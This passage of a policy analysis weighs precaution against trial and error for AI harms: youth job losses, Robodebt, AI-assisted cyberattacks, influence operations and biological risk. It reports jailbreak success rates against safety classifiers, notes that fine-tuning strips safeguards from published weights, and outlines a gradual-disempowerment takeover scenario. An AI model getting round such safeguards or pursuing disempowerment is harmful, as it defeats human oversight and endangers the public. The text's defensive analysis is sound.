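Taleb and colleagues treat ruin separately from other harms. Their approach is consistent because they state the threshold at which they stop weighing costs and benefits. But a small change in the evidence can drastically change the policy they recommend. If experts decided that people could probably recover from an AI disaster, the recommendation might change from prohibition to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

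Gardiner's maximin also switches to a different rule, but its conditions concern what people know and what they can accept, so job losses could in principle meet them. Grant and Quiggin's rule applies to any activity with unpleasant surprises, regardless of their severity. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case: people may lack precise probabilities, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. An adviser who relies on the first reason has to be as cautious about job losses as about outcomes that allow no recovery if their probabilities are equally unclear. Sunstein's principle relies only partly on the lack of precise probabilities, since two of his three reasons for it are compatible with maximising expected value.

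Jones's approach applies the same formula to extinction as to other losses. With a γ of 2, a permanent 20 per cent fall in everyone's consumption would reduce utility from 6 to 5.75, while extinction would reduce it to 0. Extinction is therefore 24 times as bad, and the figure is similar when γ is 1 or 3. If the fall lasted only ten years and society discounted the future at 2 per cent a year, extinction would be about 130 times as bad. Under this formula, extinction justifies more precaution because the loss is larger and permanent, but job losses also count.

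A 0.38 per cent chance of extinction, the superforecasters' median estimate, would deserve as much concern as a 9 per cent chance of the permanent fall or a 50 per cent chance of the ten-year one. An adviser who accepts that estimate and still wants to wait before taking precautions on jobs therefore has to show that the economic damage would be temporary.

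## Can job losses and unfair decisions be left until they show in the data?

People most often recommend a wait-and-see approach to job losses and unfair automated decisions, because both have happened before and governments can compensate the victims. People who give this advice assume that the harm would soon show up in the data and someone could then repair it.

### What the employment data show

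The most detailed evidence on labour disruption in the United States comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over or speed up the work, and compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

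Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

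Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. High interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some evidence that AI is responsible.

But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take account of education. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in young people's employment growth since November 2022 between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth.

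| Firms in the sample | No adjustment | Adjusted for education | Adjusted for education, interest rates and remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present since 2018 | −18 | −9 | −8 |
| Present since 2021 | −19 | −6 | −5 |

With all the adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so without an adjustment for this, anything else that hurt graduates would look like an effect of AI. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, and the adjustment would then remove part of AI's effect. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, although the gap had returned to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary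 of the revised study, describes the results as patterns and not as estimates of what AI caused.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers retrain, give a larger estimate. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers.

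The shortfall of 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would be less than half a million. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on the trend, but it could have the same causes.

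Other researchers find little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, workers who used chatbots earned and worked about as much as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. They also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline. Its main weakness is that the records end in December 2024, before most of the progress described earlier.

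Fairlie and Wu (2026) have more recent data in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the US government's household survey to see whether unemployment among recent graduates had jumped in the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the labour market. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, or compared with older graduates and young people without degrees.

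This result is compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is not employed in an exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. In the payroll sample, growth in other jobs offset most of the decline in exposed jobs, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 per cent. A household survey also includes too few recent graduates to detect a modest change reliably.

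A review of the wider literature published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. In another Brookings article, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, which tracks the mix of occupations, reported a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab still saw no clear link between AI and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one American study in which sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs and another in which exposed industries hired fewer young people.

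Together, the studies give good reason to reject the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. They also suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, and that AI is part of the reason, but they don't show how large a part.

### Why missing hires are hard to see

A large layoff leaves records. In the United States, employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and the government counts new claims for unemployment benefits every week. But when an employer decides not to advertise a job, neither record shows it, and the person who would have been hired never finds out.

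Suppose a firm employs 100 junior analysts, and each year a fifth of them leave or are promoted. It normally hires 20 replacements. If it starts hiring only 10 a year, it will have about 76 junior analysts after three years without dismissing anyone. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly where firms merge roles or avoid hiring.

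Standard statistics can miss the people affected. The official unemployment rate generally counts only those who have looked for work in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu added graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, though it still showed no significant increase in 2026. Averages also hide changes within small groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a sharp fall in their hiring barely changes the total.

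Attributing job losses to AI is harder still. After a layoff, a reporter can ask the employer for the reason, although the answer may be self-serving. When jobs were never created, economists have to estimate how many people firms would have hired without AI, which depends on interest rates, the pandemic and the number of new graduates.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did, solves some of these problems but creates others. One firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI next year, and another because it has lost customers to a competitor that already uses AI. Both would count as non-adopters, even though AI reduced their hiring.

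Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published their first evidence in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about the cause. An adviser who recommends waiting for the data therefore needs to say which data would be enough. If a widening gap in young people's employment is enough, the wait is already over. If the government insists on proof that AI caused the gap, it could wait many more years, because better studies might only narrow the disagreement.

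### A policy can be reversed when a worker's loss cannot

If the government does detect the harm, it can tax AI, restrict its use or pay for retraining, but these measures may come too late for workers who have already lost their jobs.

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms during the early 1980s. Several years later, these workers still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. Losses were large even for those who found new jobs in similar firms.

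*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimates how much American men who had held a job for at least three years lost in earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff. The loss equalled 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they lost the job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. If AI displaced many people at once, each would therefore probably lose more than if it displaced them gradually.

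These studies concern established workers, whereas the recent American evidence mostly concerns people who have not yet started a career. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), by Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, is a better comparison for them. It covers Canadian men who graduated from college in bad economic years. A typical recession reduced their initial earnings by about 9 per cent. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, as most of them moved to better employers. Graduates with weaker prospects recovered less, and some never caught up.

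Ten years of lower pay is a serious loss, but it is closer to the temporary damage that an adviser who favours waiting has in mind. The graduates recovered because better jobs became available after the recession. If AI keeps doing the work that juniors used to do, those jobs may not return.

Testimony to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions describes how AI could affect people without degrees. "Gateway" jobs such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service agent help them move from low-paid to better-paid work. Five of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway jobs. If these jobs disappear, people lose later promotions as well as the first wage. Even if the jobs survive, workers may learn less from them once AI does most of the tasks.

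The most studied recent case of sudden labour disruption is the "China shock", the rapid growth of American imports from China in the 2000s. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local areas whose factories faced different levels of Chinese competition. The shock stopped growing around 2010, but the areas that faced the most competition still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Few workers moved away, and government payments rose only modestly, mostly through pensions and health insurance for older people.

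*Places versus People* (2025), a later study by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, followed individual workers through the same period. After 2010, the number of jobs in the affected areas recovered completely, but largely because young people and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and retail. Former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs and never fully recovered their earnings. Someone who looked only at total employment in these areas would conclude that the harm had been reversible.

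The United States later imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, in 2018 and 2019. Autor, Beck and colleagues found in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024) that these tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the industries they protected. By then the factories had closed and their workers had grown older or left the labour force, so changing trade policy did not undo the job losses.

AI may affect workers differently from Chinese competition, which hit particular towns, some of them dependent on a single industry. Office workers mostly live in large cities with many employers. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than other workers to change occupation, and those who did tended to move into better-paid work. But factory workers could look for jobs in sectors that didn't compete with China. If AI improved at most office tasks at the same time, displaced office workers would have fewer other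 jobs to move into.

Governments could reverse the financial loss by compensating workers. Replacing 1.4 years of someone's lost earnings is expensive but possible, and society could afford it if AI made the economy much richer. An adviser who calls job losses reversible is therefore predicting that governments will pay. The American experience of trade with China is evidence against that prediction, since most of the people who lost income received nothing close to full compensation.

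### How long does help take to build?

The United States had no public unemployment insurance when the Great Depression began in 1929. Wisconsin passed the first state law in January 1932, and Congress created a national framework in August 1935. Wisconsin paid its first benefit in August 1936, but most states paid nothing until 1938 or 1939, partly because federal law required them to collect contributions for two years first. Unemployment had peaked at about 25 per cent in 1933, five years before most workers could claim benefits.

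Help with retraining has taken as long to arrive. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to support and retrain workers who lost their jobs to imports, but set such strict conditions that no worker qualified until 1969. The programme did help workers once they could qualify. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found that workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications failed, although the annual advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

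Governments can respond much faster when the institutions already exist. In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic closures, Congress extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed and others who did not normally qualify. State agencies could pay them because they had been running unemployment insurance for more than 80 years. Moving so fast also made fraud easier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud in unemployment insurance during the pandemic cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

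If AI continues to disrupt work by reducing hiring, existing institutions would not handle it very well. American unemployment insurance bases eligibility on past earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually gets nothing. Many new jobs also require qualifications that take time to earn. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

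The same report gives a range of 6 to 16 million workers, depending on how fast employers automate and how this affects demand for labour. A government that built training places for 16 million people might waste much of the money. It could reduce this risk by preparing measures that would be useful in any case, such as monthly data on hiring by age and occupation, and rules that would let first-time jobseekers claim support. It could also legislate now for benefits that expand only when an agreed indicator moves, which is related to RAND's advice on labour triggers. The indicator would have to include hiring, because unemployment could stay low while young people lost access to whole occupations.

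None of this requires a government to hold back AI. Dodwell (2026) proposes a stricter precaution in the opinion column *AI's looming impact on jobs warrants some brakes on development*. He compares AI to a new drug, which a company cannot sell without thorough testing, and argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is a reason for globally agreed rules. The comparison fails for employment because, as Gans argued, society learns how AI affects jobs mainly by using it.

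RAISE US, a private effort to prepare workers, launched in June 2026 with backing from about two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It may help show which kinds of retraining work, but it cannot change who qualifies for public benefits.

### Could job losses weaken people's power to respond?

Some workers might never recover, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that society might not be able to change course either. They think people could slowly and permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

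The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work. Companies need employees, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxes from a productive population, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

If AI did most of the work, employers and governments would depend less on people. A strike would have little effect if the employer could use AI instead. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could vote to protect their economic position, but companies that gained from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. As people lost influence, they would find it harder to resist losing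 more.

Incomes might even rise during this process. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people live well on investments or a basic income while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Growth figures would look healthy, so a government watching for poverty or unemployment could miss this loss of influence. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

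*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from displaced labour to a gradual loss of control. It suggests that governments would have to manage much of this risk by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. On this account, an adviser who takes precautions against loss of control but not labour disruption would be ignoring a possible cause of the harm they want to prevent.

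*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That objection has weakened, because AI has progressed faster than most people forecast. But employers don't necessarily replace a worker when a model can do the worker's task. Employment in AI-exposed occupations as a whole is still growing, and jobs in which AI mostly helps workers have held up. The argument requires AI to replace most human labour, and nothing like that has happened.

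Another reply is that political influence doesn't depend only on work. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies listen closely to them. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. These examples show that a state can serve people whose labour it doesn't need, at least when democratic institutions are already strong. They are less reassuring about a society where hardly anyone works. Pensioners have working relatives who share some of their interests, and Norway still needs its workers. Many oil states that weren't democracies before they became rich still aren't.

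People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any company or country that kept people in charge would lose out to rivals that did not. This is plausible for companies but less certain for governments, which have often protected farmers and other groups at considerable cost to the rest of the economy.

Nobody can give a reliable probability for gradual disempowerment, and the labour market of 2026 is far from it. The possibility still matters when deciding whether to wait, because after some point voters might no longer be able to make a government compensate them. If so, laws that share the gains from AI would be easier to pass while employers still needed most workers.

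Workers' bargaining power also affects the choice of precautions. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. Cash can replace a lost wage, but full employment would also give workers other job offers, which they could use to bargain with an employer. However, publicly funded jobs would preserve only part of that bargaining power, because they would depend on the same government whose incentives worry Kulveit and colleagues.

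### Robodebt and the slow correction of a simple error

Australia's government took more than four years to stop its Robodebt scheme, even though unfair automated decisions seem better suited to a wait-and-see approach than job losses are. Each decision, including those made under Robodebt, affects an identifiable person and leaves a record, and the government can cancel it and refund the money.

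From 2015, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only income for the year, so the government's system divided the annual figure evenly among the fortnights. Suppose someone had no income for half the year and correctly claimed benefits, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system would show an overpayment for the months without work.

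The government then required the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

The error was not hard to discover. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law (*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). Welfare recipients and journalists were complaining publicly by the end of 2016. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other people with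 the same kind of debt did not learn of the ruling.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It announced refunds in May 2020.

Feedback was slow partly because the victims lived all over the country and dealt with the government separately, so each saw only one disputed debt, which might have been an ordinary mistake. Many were poor, and paying a few thousand dollars was easier than going to court. Officials saw the whole pattern, but they assumed that people who disputed their debts had probably been overpaid. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with no debt to rule on.

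Refunds did not repair all the damage. Some people had borrowed money or gone without necessities to pay debts they did not owe. The royal commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, whose errors can be harder to explain. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The algorithm treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and parents could not find out why officials had singled them out. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

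In the earlier model's terms, Australia could have learned by testing. Officials could have taken a few thousand old cases in which they knew each fortnight's income, applied the averaging method and counted the false debts. This would have taken weeks and harmed nobody, and trying the scheme on the public taught the government almost nothing that such a test would not have shown.

Such a test would not reveal every unfair decision, because staff may not use a system as its designers intended. A government that relies on complaints to find the remaining errors has to make complaining easy and look for patterns in the results. It could suspend collection while a person disputes a debt, publish tribunal rulings and require officials to review every similar case when one claimant wins. Under those rules, Carney's decision could have stopped Robodebt in 2017.

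## Can AI misuse be handled by trial and error?

Trial and error can work against misuse if society survives each attack, notices it and fixes the weakness before others exploit it. But attackers learn from their attempts too, and many try to avoid detection. How well trial and error works therefore depends on the kind of misuse.

| | Cyberattacks | Influence campaigns | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
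| Reversibility | Owners can usually repair systems, but can't recover leaked data | People can correct a false claim, but a vote it swayed usually stands | Deaths are permanent, and a contagious disease may spread out of control |
| Observability | Victims notice many attacks, but often can't tell whether AI played a part | Nobody knows what share goes undetected | Preparations are easy to hide, and the source of an outbreak may be unclear |
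| Feedback time | Hours to months | Months or years, if feedback comes at all | Weeks to detect an outbreak, and months to make a vaccine |

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September 2026. The attackers use software that directs AI agents to search for weaknesses and break in. The software was originally meant to help security testers find weaknesses for owners to fix. Attackers run it on cheap models that anyone can download, or on other models through illegally resold access.

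The agents are fast, thorough and cheap, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that standard security practice would prevent nearly all their attacks. The agents are also easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. These are good conditions for trial and error, because victims can usually see what went wrong and already know how to fix it.

Attacks can increase quickly, as figures from Japan show. According to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks, businesses reported 303 cases of unauthorised access in September, or about 10 a day. In the first 16 days of October they reported 830, or about 52 a day. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 cases for the whole previous financial year.

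It is less clear how much of this increase is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese figures, says AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's summary doesn't mention AI. According to the summary, a company and its contractor may also both report the same incident. In 3 per cent of cases in April, businesses could not say how many people were affected. By October this had risen to 24 per cent, so companies were noticing break-ins without knowing how much the attackers had taken.

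Some of the damage is permanent. A company can rebuild a server and its customers can change their passwords, but nobody can make a leaked address or medical record secret again.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders had to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a security audit had identified one of them in 2024. PHP's developers did not fix it then, partly because every solution risked breaking other software and partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

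In 2026, researchers using AI tools worked out how to do so. The security company Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and OpenAI and two other companies also found them. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, spent more than two months preparing a fix while trying to keep the flaws secret. Two days before the release, rumours began to spread, Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and another company released the fix early. The foundation published its patches on 21 October. Attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, according to SecurityWeek's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

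Many people expected a wave of break-ins, but it had not come by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that researchers instead watched attacks on decoy servers, set up to attract attackers. One group of decoys received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Another researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys that he had deliberately made easy to attack. The decoys let defenders learn by testing, because they could study real attacks without a real victim.

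At first there were no reported victims, but on 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. This Week in Security's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) credits the secret preparation with preventing many attacks, but says luck also helped because the flaws were hard to exploit. The danger continues, since researchers at Cisco estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

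Defenders also have less and less time to respond. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm a16z, describes an attack on print-management software that began on 31 August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into a real victim's system in under four hours, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries.

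If an organisation installs each patch at a random time within 30 days of its release, and attackers need four days to develop a working attack, there is an 87 per cent chance that the organisation will still be unpatched when the attack is ready. A seven-day limit would reduce this to 43 per cent. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

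A few cyberattacks could do much more damage than ordinary hacking, for example by cutting off electricity or disabling hospitals. The most costly so far is probably NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Even then, the companies it hit rebuilt their networks and were able to improve their defences. An adviser who favours trial and error for ordinary hacking could still reasonably want power grid operators to take precautions.

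### How many influence campaigns go undetected?

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company banned in October 2026. Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Iranians invented seven journalists and used their names on nearly 100 articles.

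OpenAI learned of the Russian campaign largely because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was their main use of it, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with its models. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, adds that the reports revealed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had used a downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI would not have seen the reports.

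The known cases therefore can't show how common such campaigns are. They are also weak evidence of how well the campaigns work, because people reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their success. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 for impact, the highest rating it has given to any campaign it has disrupted, but found that the Iranians' AI-written comments attracted little attention.

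A method ecologists use to count animals that hide could help estimate how many campaigns go undetected. Suppose OpenAI finds 20 campaigns in a year, a social media company finds 30, and six appear on both lists. The social media company has then found six of OpenAI's 20, or 30 per cent. If it also finds 30 per cent of all campaigns, there are about 100 in total, and the two companies together missed about 56. The estimate is probably too low, because both companies seem likely to catch the same careless operators.

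A social media company could also hire testers to run harmless fake accounts and count how many its staff detect. Without this kind of estimate, a government that sees fewer campaigns can't tell whether its measures are working or the operators are hiding better.

Detection may also come too late. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a covert online campaign for the leading candidate. Romania held a new election in May 2025, so even an election result is sometimes reversible. But annulling an election deprives voters of a result many of them wanted, and it requires evidence of interference within weeks. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to handle campaigns just before a close election, though it is reasonable for minor ones.

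### Why few biological attacks is weak evidence of safety

Biological attacks have been rare and have killed few people. The deadliest in recent decades was probably the mailing of anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five. The attack led Congress to tighten controls on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so trial and error can work for attacks with pathogens that don't spread from person to person.

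The record is much less reassuring about larger attacks. If the chance of a biological attack that killed thousands had been 4 per cent a year, there would still have been a 13 per cent chance of seeing none in 50 years. More importantly, the record comes from a period when would-be attackers had no help from AI.

Whether the record of past attacks is a good guide to AI misuse depends on why attacks have been so rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the intention to kill large numbers of people, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If such groups fail because they lack knowledge, a model that supplies it could make past failures irrelevant. The record remains a better guide if they fail because materials are hard to obtain or practical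 skills take years to learn. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to tell how much material obstacles matter.

A contagious disease could also do most of its damage before anyone learned from it. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Scientists developed vaccines unusually quickly, but regulators did not authorise the first widely used ones until about 11 months after the virus's genome became public. If infections double every five days, they grow 64-fold during a 30-day delay in responding.

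Survivors of a pandemic could learn to prepare better for the next one, but no improvement would be likely to justify the deaths.

### Acting before the threshold is certain

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution against this risk. The company's policy requires these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological or similar weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

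The evidence came from tests of knowledge and planning, since nobody could ethically test whether the model would help someone carry out an attack. In one small trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Someone with a better plan might still fail to acquire a weapon, so the real danger remained uncertain.

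The safeguards included filters that block a narrow range of questions about weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the filters, which reduced the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. With the filters, the model refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and required about 24 per cent more computing power to run.

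Suppose that safeguards cost $100 million a year, and that a government values each life at $10 million. If a biological attack would kill a million people, the safeguards are worthwhile if they reduce its annual probability by at least 1 in 100,000. If a cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage, the safeguards would have to reduce its annual probability by at least 1 in 100. The government could therefore act on much weaker evidence for biological attacks than for cyberattacks without applying a double standard.

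The precaution was also easy to reverse, because Anthropic could loosen the filters if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It could learn from harmless requests blocked by mistake and adjust the filters. The main weakness is that one company's safeguards do little to stop an attacker who can use another company's model. Anthropic also judged its own product, so the public had to trust it to be equally cautious when a precaution would be expensive.

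### Was the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview justified?

In April 2026 Anthropic took a more costly precaution by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software under Project Glasswing, the limited trial described earlier. In June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

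The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. But it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic's concern was therefore partly justified.

The PHP case suggests that a jump in models' ability to exploit flaws can be dangerous even if they get no better at finding them. One of the flaws had been known since 2024, but developers treated it as urgent only when someone showed how to exploit it. Many other known flaws may have gone unfixed for the same reason, and a model that can exploit them would make them dangerous.

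If Mythos was seven months ahead, as Epoch estimated, other developers could be expected to have comparable models by about November 2026. The restriction could therefore give defenders a few months to prepare, but it couldn't permanently keep the ability from attackers. Two months was a modest delay for this purpose, and Anthropic could extend or end the restriction as it learned more, because it still controlled the model.

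### Does wide access help defenders more?

Restricting access to a model also affects people who would use it for defence. OpenAI argues that advanced AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, which suggests that defenders were making good use of AI.

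A programme for selected organisations also tends to leave out the weakest ones. The schools in the print-server attack were unlikely candidates for Project Glasswing. Models that anyone can download are cheap, and an organisation can use them to check confidential code without sending it to an AI company.

But defenders benefit only if someone writes a fix and others install it. This Week in Security reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more reports of flaws but has roughly the same number of contributors. Attackers can also let an agent try thousands of things and lose little when most of them fail, but a defender's agent might mistakenly shut down a hospital's computers. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* acknowledges that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. One of the agency's technology chiefs expects AI to favour attackers in the short term.

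Giving defenders access first and everyone else access later keeps many of the benefits. This works best for software, where a head start gives people time to install fixes. The argument for wide access is weaker when the risk is biological weapons. AI can help researchers design vaccines, but protecting a population takes much longer than sending out a software patch.

### Publishing weights and cryptographic weaknesses

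OpenAI could ban the Russian and Iranian accounts because they used its service. If it had published the model's weights, it could not have banned anyone or added filters to the copies people already had. Users can also remove many safeguards from a published model by training it further.

Developers can make a model safer before publishing it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and after publication the developer could not add a filter to prevent this.

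The earlier reasoning about irreversible steps favours withholding a model's weights if the model might help with biological weapons. The case is weaker if an equally capable model is already public, because one more release would add little danger.

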